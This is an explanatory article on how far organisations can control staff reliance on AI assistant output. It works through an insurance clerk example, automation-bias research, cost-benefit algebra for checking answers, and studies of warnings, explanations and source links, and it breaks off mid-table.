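# Limits of organisational control over how individuals interpret AI output

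## From a model's output to a person's action

Companies, public agencies and hospitals increasingly give their staff, and often their customers or patients, AI systems that answer questions and draft text. The organisation picks the system and sets the conditions of use, but the person reading each answer decides what it means and whether to act on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how far an organisation can steer those decisions. The question has become a practical one for managers and courts since chatbots became part of ordinary office work.

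Suppose a storm leaves water in an insurance customer's basement, and the customer asks the insurer whether the policy covers the damage. A clerk puts the question to the company's AI assistant, which replies in fluent prose that the policy covers it and cites the storm section. But the water came up through a drain, and the policy excludes that. The clerk writes to the customer that the policy covers the damage. The customer hires a contractor, and some weeks later the insurer refuses the claim.

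The case is fictional, but insurers already work in roughly this way. Insurance Journal's training article *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026) opens with nearly the same scene, in which a customer asks about storm damage to a building and an employee uses AI to draft a reassuring email. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, questioned 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), about 64% of the uses were internal and 36% faced customers, so employees read the AI output in more of these uses than policyholders do.

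The provider is the company that developed the AI system and supplies it to others. The insurer is the deploying organisation, or deployer, which puts the system to use and gives people access to it. The clerk is the end user, who reads the output and decides what to do. The customer saw only the clerk's letter. If the insurer had put the same assistant on its website, the customer would have been the end user, and the insurer would have had no authority over them.

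### What counts as relying on an answer

Reliance means letting an AI output affect one's decision, even if one claims not to trust it. A clerk who calls the assistant hopeless but copies its answer into a letter has relied on it. Overreliance is acting on a wrong output. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one, as when the assistant correctly reports that a policy covers hail and the clerk turns the customer away. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

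Under that definition, a clerk who grows wary and accepts fewer answers of every kind has not become better at using the assistant, because he rejects more correct answers along with the wrong ones. A clerk who accepts everything from a very accurate system may get good results, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that he is merely complying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that simply counting how often people's answers match an AI's cannot separate real reliance from cases where they would have given the same answer unaided.

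Overreliance in this sense means accepting a wrong answer, regardless of how carefully the person checked it. A clerk who looked carefully but missed the exclusion has overrelied just as much as one who never looked. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question.

### Suspecting, verifying, relying

The clerk could have caught the error at more than one point between reading the answer and finishing the letter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one: suspicion, verification and reliance. Suspicion, called skepticism in the paper, is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against at least one other source. The paper separates attempted from successful verification, since a person can check and still miss the error.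 Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

Suspicion needs a trigger, and Blanchard and colleagues describe two. One is the answer itself, which may contradict something the clerk remembers or simply sound odd. The other is knowledge about a type of content. A clerk who knows that assistants tend to make mistakes about exclusions would be wary of any answer about them, however well it reads. This second trigger is plausible but untested, because none of the studies they review compared riskier and safer content in the same experiment.

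People's own accounts fit the first route better. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, one participant verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another went by gut instinct. Some also checked when the stakes were high, such as for a university essay. Waiting for an answer to look wrong is a weak check because a hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or that its source does not support, usually looks fine. The clerk's reply, for example, was fluent and included a policy reference.

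People who suspect an AI answer is wrong can check it and still miss the error. The clerk might open last year's edition of the policy, or read the storm section and stop before the exclusions. He might ask the assistant whether it is sure, which means relying on the same system that made the mistake. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) provides a fairly clear example. In the study, 192 people were given eight hard medical questions, each with a prepared AI answer, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could open links or search Google from the same page, but they still went along with 52% to 57% of the wrong answers, depending on how the page displayed the AI's uncertainty. In the group that saw no uncertainty display, participants reported using an internet search on 57% of the wrong answers. One person described searching carefully and being very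 confident in the results, but scored 50%.

The questions offered two choices, so guessing would get 50% right, and the researchers had picked questions that lay people could not easily look up. A clerk with the right policy document has an easier job, though how much easier depends on whether the document is to hand and whether he knows where to look for exclusions.

The last step can also fail on its own. The clerk may find the exclusion and send the letter anyway, because the queue is long or because he assumes the assistant's answer reflects an amendment he hasn't seen. Blanchard and colleagues review a study by Liu and others in which 77 people used a chatbot into which the researchers had inserted misinformation. One habit that distinguished the people who overrelied most was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it. Hesitation is weaker than a confirmed error, but in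 both cases the person doubts the answer and still acts on it. People also reject answers on a hunch, without having found anything wrong with them.

The steps need not come in order. An insurer that requires its clerks to look up every answer gets verification without suspicion, at least nominally. Researchers mostly see only the end of the process. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When an experiment finds that people accepted fewer wrong answers, it is often hard to tell whether they doubted more, checked better or just accepted fewer answers overall.

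### How the steps combine

If an error has to survive each step to reach the customer, a short formula describes how many do. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that the user suspects and checks, *v* the share of those checks that find the error, and *a* the share of findings that the user acts on. Then:

Share of errors stopped = *s* × *v* × *a*

Share of all answers that are wrong and still used = *e* × (1 − *s* × *v* × *a*)

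In a made-up example, the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, clerks suspect and check 40% of the wrong answers, 80% of those checks find the error, and clerks act on 90% of the errors they find. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong. Clerks check 200 of these, find the error in 160 and act on 144, which stops 28.8% of the errors. The other 356 wrong answers, more than seven in ten of the errors and 3.56% of all answers, still go out to customers, even though none of the three rates for the clerks looks alarming by itself.

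The share of errors stopped can be no larger than the smallest factor. Even if these clerks checked and followed through perfectly, they would stop only 40% of errors, because they never look at the rest. A better model that halved the error rate to 2.5% would, with the clerks unchanged, reduce the share of wrong answers in use to 1.78%. To get the same result from the clerks alone, the insurer would need them to suspect and check about 89% of wrong answers instead of 40%.

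The factors also affect one another, which the formula doesn't show. Suppose the insurer orders a check of every answer, and the hurried clerks now find only 30% of the errors. Then *s* rises to 100%, *v* falls to 30%, and the share of errors stopped drops to 27%, slightly worse than before the order. A better model can also lead people to check less, because they have less incentive to look for rare errors. The formula counts only errors caught by checking, so it leaves out answers that people discard on a hunch. It also doesn't account for underreliance. A clerk who rejected every answer would stop all 500 errors but lose 9,500 correct answers.

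Nobody has good field values for all these quantities. Biswas and Lin (2026) come closest to measuring *s* in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, where they used an AI classifier to label 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of these, a user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The true *s* could be well above or below this figure, because it covers both right and wrong answers and the logs don't show whether users checked answers elsewhere. The figure also averages over very different conversations. In the most questioning tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. If clerks vary as much as conversations do, one average for a claims department will describe few of the people in it.

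### What the insurer sets and what it can only influence

Several things about the clerk's situation are the insurer's to decide outright.

| The insurer sets | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|
| Model | Which provider's system answers the question, and in which version |
| Data | Whether the assistant can read this customer's policy or only a general product guide |
| Display | Whether the relevant exclusions appear next to the answer |
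| Permissions | Whether the clerk can send a letter about coverage without a second signature |
| Workload | How many letters the clerk has to finish in a day |
| Pay | Whether a bonus rewards speed or accuracy |
| Rules | Which answers the clerk must check, and against what |

The list is slightly different for a chatbot that customers use directly. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, lists the chatbot's place on the site, the login in front of it, the branding around it, the subjects it invites, the account data it can use and the questions it passes to a person. The commentary calls the result a "reliance environment" and treats it as the organisation's choice.

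The insurer's choice of model and data changes *e* without involving the clerk. Requiring a second signature brings in another reader before the clerk's mistake can reach the customer. Most of the other settings work only through what the clerk does with them, so the insurer has less control over their effect.

The insurer can put the exclusion on the screen, but it cannot make the clerk take it in. It can warn that the assistant makes mistakes, but a clerk who has seen the assistant be right two hundred times will form his own belief about how often it is wrong. The insurer can also require a check and have the software record a click, but the click looks the same whether or not the clerk read the clause. He may instead put the customer's question to a chatbot on his own phone, in which case the insurer has chosen neither the model nor the display and will probably never learn that it happened.

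### Origins in the study of automation

Engineers first met this problem in control rooms and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers automate a process plant because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave that same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators were made to keep a log to force them to pay attention, but they could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

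Bainbridge's more serious objection is that if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human operator has no adequate standard for judging the computer. The operator can decide only whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this task impossible. She also reported that operators resisted automation at one plant, where those working nights took back manual control whenever no manager was there.

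Only some of this applies to the clerk. He reads a fresh answer every few minutes, so the half-hour limit on staring at a quiet display hardly applies to him, and unlike the operator of a fast-running process, he has time to look up a clause. The point about knowledge applies better. An insurer may buy an assistant because it works through policy wordings faster than the staff do, and then depend on the staff to notice when it gets them wrong.

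Automation bias, a term from aviation research, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced it to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The clerk's letter is a commission error. If the assistant had left out a filing deadline and the clerk hadn't noticed, that would have been an omission error.

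In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could err and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six directives that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. An organisation can therefore benefit from a tool even if it leads staff into errors they would not otherwise make.

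The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams.

Skitka also tested whether people who follow a wrong directive see the contrary evidence and discount it or never look at it. In a written scenario, 70 students chose between a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed about which engine was failing. This time the text gave them both readings and stated how reliable each source was. The preference for the computer disappeared, and on average the students chose the more reliable source. A second scenario, about a car, gave the same average result. The students who obeyed the false directives in the flight task had therefore most likely not looked at the gauges.

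## Why people accept output without checking it

Checking the gauges would have taken Skitka's students time and attention, and it would usually have found no error because the aid was usually right. An insurance clerk with a queue of letters is in much the same position, and simple algebra shows when a check is worth his effort.

### When a check pays

Let *e* again be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. A clerk who sends an answer unchecked can expect to lose *e* × *L*. A clerk who checks pays *c* every time, and still loses *L* when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so his expected cost is *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

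*c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *e* × *L*

which simplifies to

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left-hand side is what a check is worth. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the insurer's AI assistant is wrong 2% of the time. A proper check finds 80% of errors and takes the clerk 20 minutes, which costs £8 at £24 an hour. A wrong letter costs the insurer £5,000 on average in complaints, legal fees and claims it ends up paying. The clerk pays none of this, but he gets a reprimand and spends an unpleasant afternoon putting things right, which he would pay perhaps £100 to avoid.

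| | Insurer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (*L*) | £5,000 | £100 |
| Value of a check (*e* × *d* × *L*) | £80 | £1.60 |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | £8 | £8 |
| Error rate at which a check breaks even (*c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)) | 0.2% | 10% |

Checking 10,000 letters would cost the insurer £80,000 and prevent 160 errors worth £800,000. The clerks would put in effort worth the same £80,000 to save themselves £16,000 worth of trouble. A clerk may therefore skip the check without being lazy or confused about the assistant. At any error rate between 0.2% and 10%, checking is worthwhile for the insurer but not for the clerk. To make it worthwhile for him at 2%, his own loss from an error would have to rise from £100 to £500, or the check would have to take four minutes instead of 20.

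Using £8 for both is a simplification, because the insurer pays wages for the check, while the clerk loses time he could spend on his queue. That loss matters little to him on a quiet day and a lot when he is behind on a target.

When the assistant's error rate is below 0.2%, checking every letter costs even the insurer more than it saves. At 0.1%, 10,000 letters would contain ten errors. Checking them all would cost £80,000, find eight of the errors and save £40,000. But these figures are based on the average letter. Where a mistake would cost £50,000, the break-even rate is 0.02%. An assistant that is wrong on 0.1% of all questions might also be wrong on 3% of questions about exclusions. This insurer should therefore drop the general check and check only letters that involve exclusions or large sums. The £5,000 average cost of an error also excludes customer losses that the insurer never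 repays, such as the contractor's bill for the flooded basement. Including those losses would justify more checking.

The clerk doesn't know *e* and has to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare errors. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time has about an even chance of giving 34 answers in a row without a mistake. If the clerk misses a mistake, he counts the answer as correct, and any complaint may go to someone else weeks later. His estimate will therefore tend to be too low, which makes a check seem worth even less than £1.60.

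### Following wrong answers to easy puzzles

If people were only weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check more when checking is easy. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning puzzles. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a correct answer that takes a little arithmetic. In Study 1, one group of 121 people worked alone, and another 238 had a ChatGPT window next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification either way.

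People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The averages for people with the assistant include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

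The people with the assistant were also more confident, at 77% on average against 65% for those working alone, even though about half the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Study 1 measured confidence only once, after all seven puzzles, so its results can't show how sure anyone was of a particular wrong answer.

Study 1 offered no reward for a correct answer, so *L* was close to zero and a cost-benefit account would predict very little checking. But the people working alone had just as little at stake and still got almost half the puzzles right. Having an answer at hand seems to have replaced reasoning that some people would otherwise have done without a reward. When Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and gave feedback in a later study, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

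Study 2 tested the effect of time pressure. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with it. It hardly affected how often people who opened the chat followed a wrong answer, which was 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. But under the limit, people who had consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all the studies. This was probably in part because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. A hurried clerk may doubt the assistant as often as anyone else but not have time to find out what the policy covers.

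In both studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in Study 1, but this link did not appear in Study 2, so trust seems to be the more consistent predictor.

The assistant's error rate makes these results hard to apply to an office. It was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an insurer would knowingly buy, and participants had no warning of this. Habitually following such an assistant is risky, but the same habit would serve people well with an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time. The figures from Study 1 give a rough idea of where the line falls. If people behaved in the same way at every error rate, their accuracy with the assistant would be

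71.0% × (1 − *e*) + 31.5% × *e*

This is higher than the 45.8% that people scored alone as long as *e* is below about 64%. Even when half the assistant's answers were wrong, people scored slightly higher with it on average, at about 51%.

Shaw and Nave do not list the error rate among their limitations, but they acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best thing to do. Nave repeated this in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), saying that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". That is a reasonable defence of the habit on average, but it doesn't help with an individual letter, because someone who has stopped evaluating answers can't tell which ones are wrong.

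### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would have preferred not to answer. A clerk can often avoid answering by telling the customer that he needs to ask a coverage specialist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the language model they used almost always got them wrong.

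In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
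| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. The advice must therefore have led people to drop answers they would otherwise have got right. In experiment 2, which asked about confidence after every question, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

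Financial incentives corrected some of this. People who could ask for advice did so slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the three experiments. In the last two, the incentives made no real difference to the accuracy of people without AI, so they probably worked by getting people to override the advice. In experiments 3 and 4, the incentives also led people with AI to decline slightly more often, though still far less often than people without AI. The confidence of people with AI hardly changed, falling from 76 to 74.

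Under these payment rules, answering makes sense only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 4, people who saw the advice and had money at stake got 14% of questions right, declined 7% and got the other 79% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 6.5 cents per question. People without the advice got 27% right, declined 39% and got 34% wrong, a loss of less than a cent per question. Ten cents is a small stake, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that a larger one, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have a stronger effect.

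They also point out that nobody has tested whether the drop in people declining to answer is as large when the AI is usually right. With such an AI, answering more questions would often be an improvement. Film trivia that a model nearly always gets wrong is about as unfavourable a test as one could design. Still, experiment 4 resembles a common office arrangement. Software puts a suggested answer at the top of the case before the clerk has thought about it, so he may never notice that he doesn't know the answer himself.

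### How researchers measure reliance

An AI's answer can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

A single acceptance rate is a poor measure of people's judgement because it combines right and wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who opened the chat accepted about 86% of the assistant's answers overall, including 93% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The 13-point gap shows that they could not tell the two apart very well.

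*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes two measures that start from the person's own answer, so that mere agreement with the AI doesn't count as reliance. The switch fraction is how often people change that answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

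If a clerk estimates a repair at £4,000, the assistant suggests £6,000 and the clerk settles on £5,000, the weight is 0.5, because he moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice and 1 means he adopted it completely. People typically move only about a third of the way towards advice from humans, according to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so researchers have to calculate both separately for right and wrong advice.

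Both are also awkward to apply to a chatbot. A clerk might accept the chatbot's account of the storm section, reject its conclusion, ask two more questions and copy one paragraph into his letter. He has relied on the chatbot to some extent, but he did not accept or reject its advice at any single moment.

Judging each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right can also mislead, because someone may have had good reason to follow advice that happened to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best use of it. Under this definition, people over-rely if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker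 would, so a single wrong answer is not enough to show over-reliance.

Suppose the clerk and the assistant disagree on 100 coverage questions. The assistant is right on 70 and the clerk on 30, and the file always contains enough to show who is right. The ideal decision-maker would get all 100 right. The clerk sides with the assistant 80 times and is right on 60 of those, and keeps his own answer 20 times and is right on 10. He gets 70 right, which is 30 fewer than the ideal decision-maker and the same number he would have got by following the assistant every time.

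An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the assistant 80 times would do so on the 70 questions it got right and ten others, giving 90 correct answers. Ten of the clerk's 30 lost answers therefore come from siding with the assistant too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 20 come from siding with it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources instead of always following the better one. Here that gain is 100 − 70 = 30, so the losses are one-third and two-thirds.

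The two losses need different remedies. This clerk needs a way to tell which answers to doubt. If the insurer simply made him warier, so that he rejected ten more of the assistant's answers at random, seven or eight of those answers would be correct, and he would end up with about 65 correct instead of 70.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did side with the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main calculation treats the experiment's data as the full truth, which exaggerates what an ideal decision-maker could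 achieve, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusion. The method requires a record of what each person would have answered without the AI, and few offices collect one.

Any of these measures can mislead if researchers report only an average. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave separated the 315 people who used the assistant at least twice from the 170 who used it once or never. With no time limit, the frequent users got 80.0% of puzzles right when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. It was wrong about half the time, so they averaged around 50%. The others averaged 51.5%, and whether the assistant was right made no significant difference to their accuracy. The two groups therefore look the same by average accuracy alone. If the assistant had been wrong 2% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the frequent users would have scored about 79% and the others would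 still have been near 51%.

If a claims department accepts 90% of its AI assistant's answers, every clerk may be rejecting one in ten, or nine in ten clerks may be accepting everything while the rest refuse to use the assistant. Those who accept everything might need help spotting errors, while those who refuse to use it might need persuading that the assistant is any good.

### What better models change

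The best models now make few mistakes on simple questions, but a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on another try or when asked a close variant. Researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

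Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, so its error rates don't carry over to insurance letters. The inconsistency matters more for the clerk. If the assistant correctly answers a question about a burst pipe, he may assume that it can handle burst pipes, but it could get the next one wrong because the customer worded the question differently. Some weaknesses, such as misreading images, are easier to learn. Questions that depended on seeing an image correctly produced 73% of the wrong answers, although that share also depends on how many such questions the test contained. A clerk with limited time might do well to save his checks for answers based on photographs or scanned forms.

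*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that errors also get harder to detect as AI improves, because its answers look more convincing. If a check found only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the error rate at which checking breaks even would double, to 0.4% for the insurer and 20% for the clerk. Both would have less reason to check, even if the assistant was wrong just as often.

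A lower error rate can also leave customers no better off. Suppose the clerk checks whenever it is worth his while, which in the original example is when the assistant is wrong more than 10% of the time. If the assistant is wrong 12% of the time, he checks everything, catches 80% of the errors and lets 2.4% of letters go out wrong. The insurer then upgrades to an assistant that is wrong 8% of the time. The clerk stops checking, and 8% of letters go out wrong. Customers get fewer wrong letters than before the upgrade only if the assistant's error rate falls below 2.4%. Real clerks would not all stop at the same point, so the change would be more gradual. The insurer saves the cost of the checks, but at £5,000 an error, that saving is small compared with the cost of the extra errors.

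In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a formal model in which people have less incentive to make an effort as AI quality rises, so a better algorithm can produce worse results overall. He tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, with a random subset receiving AI recommendations. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI. The recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

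If the group with the better AI really did follow it blindly, they should have done about as well as that AI alone. In that case, the other group's attention must have improved their results by more than the difference in quality between the two systems. That can only happen when people know something the AI doesn't and the gap between the systems is fairly small.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Participants would have done better by always following the AI, whatever form its help took. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the participants' opinions as well. An insurer could find out whether the same is true of its clerks by having them answer a sample of coverage questions on their own and comparing their answers with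 the AI assistant's, separately for each kind of question.

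## Warnings, sources, explanations and confidence signals

An insurer that wants its clerks to catch more of the assistant's mistakes can start by adding to each answer a standing warning, an explanation from the assistant, links to the policy clauses behind it, or an estimate of how likely it is to be right. These differ mainly in how much they reveal about the particular answer. A standing warning is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help the clerk tell them apart. A link to the exclusion for water from drains would have let him see the mistake, provided he read the clause.

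### General warnings

ChatGPT displays the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

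The word "fail" in the title overstates the result, because the confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a change. The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, at 0.15 on the weight-of-advice scale, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. The warning had little trust to reduce, so the trial does not show how it would affect people who trust ChatGPT too much. The trial also does not show whether the warning helps people catch errors, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses.

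A longer warning can lower people's trust in AI without making them less persuaded by an article it wrote. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had American adults read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group first read a 174-word passage on how AI picks up human biases and invents facts, and another saw ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer after the article. The long passage lowered general trust in AI-generated information, but the disclaimer had no significant effect on it. Neither significantly reduced agreement with the article's claims.

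The second experiment, with 620 people, added a 77-word correction after the article. The correction described some of the article's arguments as misleading and listed the main criticisms of the theory. It did reduce agreement with the claims, and among people who read both the long warning and the correction, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read only the warning distrusted the article but did not know enough economics to find its flaws.

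Agreement did not differ significantly between the group that read only the correction and the group that read only the warning, so the contrast between warning and correction is less sharp than it sounds. A correction is also of limited use to an insurer, because someone has to know that an answer is wrong before writing a correction, and by then the insurer could fix the answer instead.

Among the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, though they are among the easiest to deploy. Warnings about where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In research by Cabrera and others, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. An insurer, for example, could show a warning only when an answer concerns policy exclusions. It would first have to test whether its assistant tends to get exclusions wrong, and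 repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an implied answer

The best evidence for a general warning comes from an online experiment with 400 people, which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) describe in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice right or wrong with equal probability.

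One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with some words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been uncertain. The fourth got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

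| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. They may also have led people to accept less right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people cannot tell the two apart. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, while the other two did not raise it significantly.

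None of the three devices significantly improved the ratio in the jar task. People who got the implied answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many seem to have ignored the advice. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, they relied on 67% of the helpful advice and 57% of the unhelpful advice, compared with 91% and 85% among people who saw plain advice.

Bo and colleagues think the disclaimer may have worked on the logic questions because it required little extra effort and interrupted people's habit of accepting advice. The result may also have been due to chance, since it was one significant finding (p = 0.04) among twelve comparisons of that ratio. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers. Each person saw it only four times, whereas a clerk might see it hundreds of times a week. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed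 disclaimer to work best on new or occasional users.

A more basic problem was that the highlighting was based on the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word, with red for anything below about 37% and pink for anything else below about 61%. A word can get a low probability just because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "because" and "since", and every word in a false sentence can get a high one. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

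The value of a device that reduces reliance on right and wrong advice alike depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI were right in nine out of ten cases where it disagreed with the person, and people behaved as they did on the logic questions. They would then make the right choice, by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, about 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighted words. The fall would occur because highlighting would lead them to reject far more right advice than wrong advice.

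### Explanations and sources

Language models usually give reasons for their answers unprompted. These reasons support the answer but do not necessarily reflect how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations help people judge an answer. In the study, 308 people each received eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, and saw a response to each question from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

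| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
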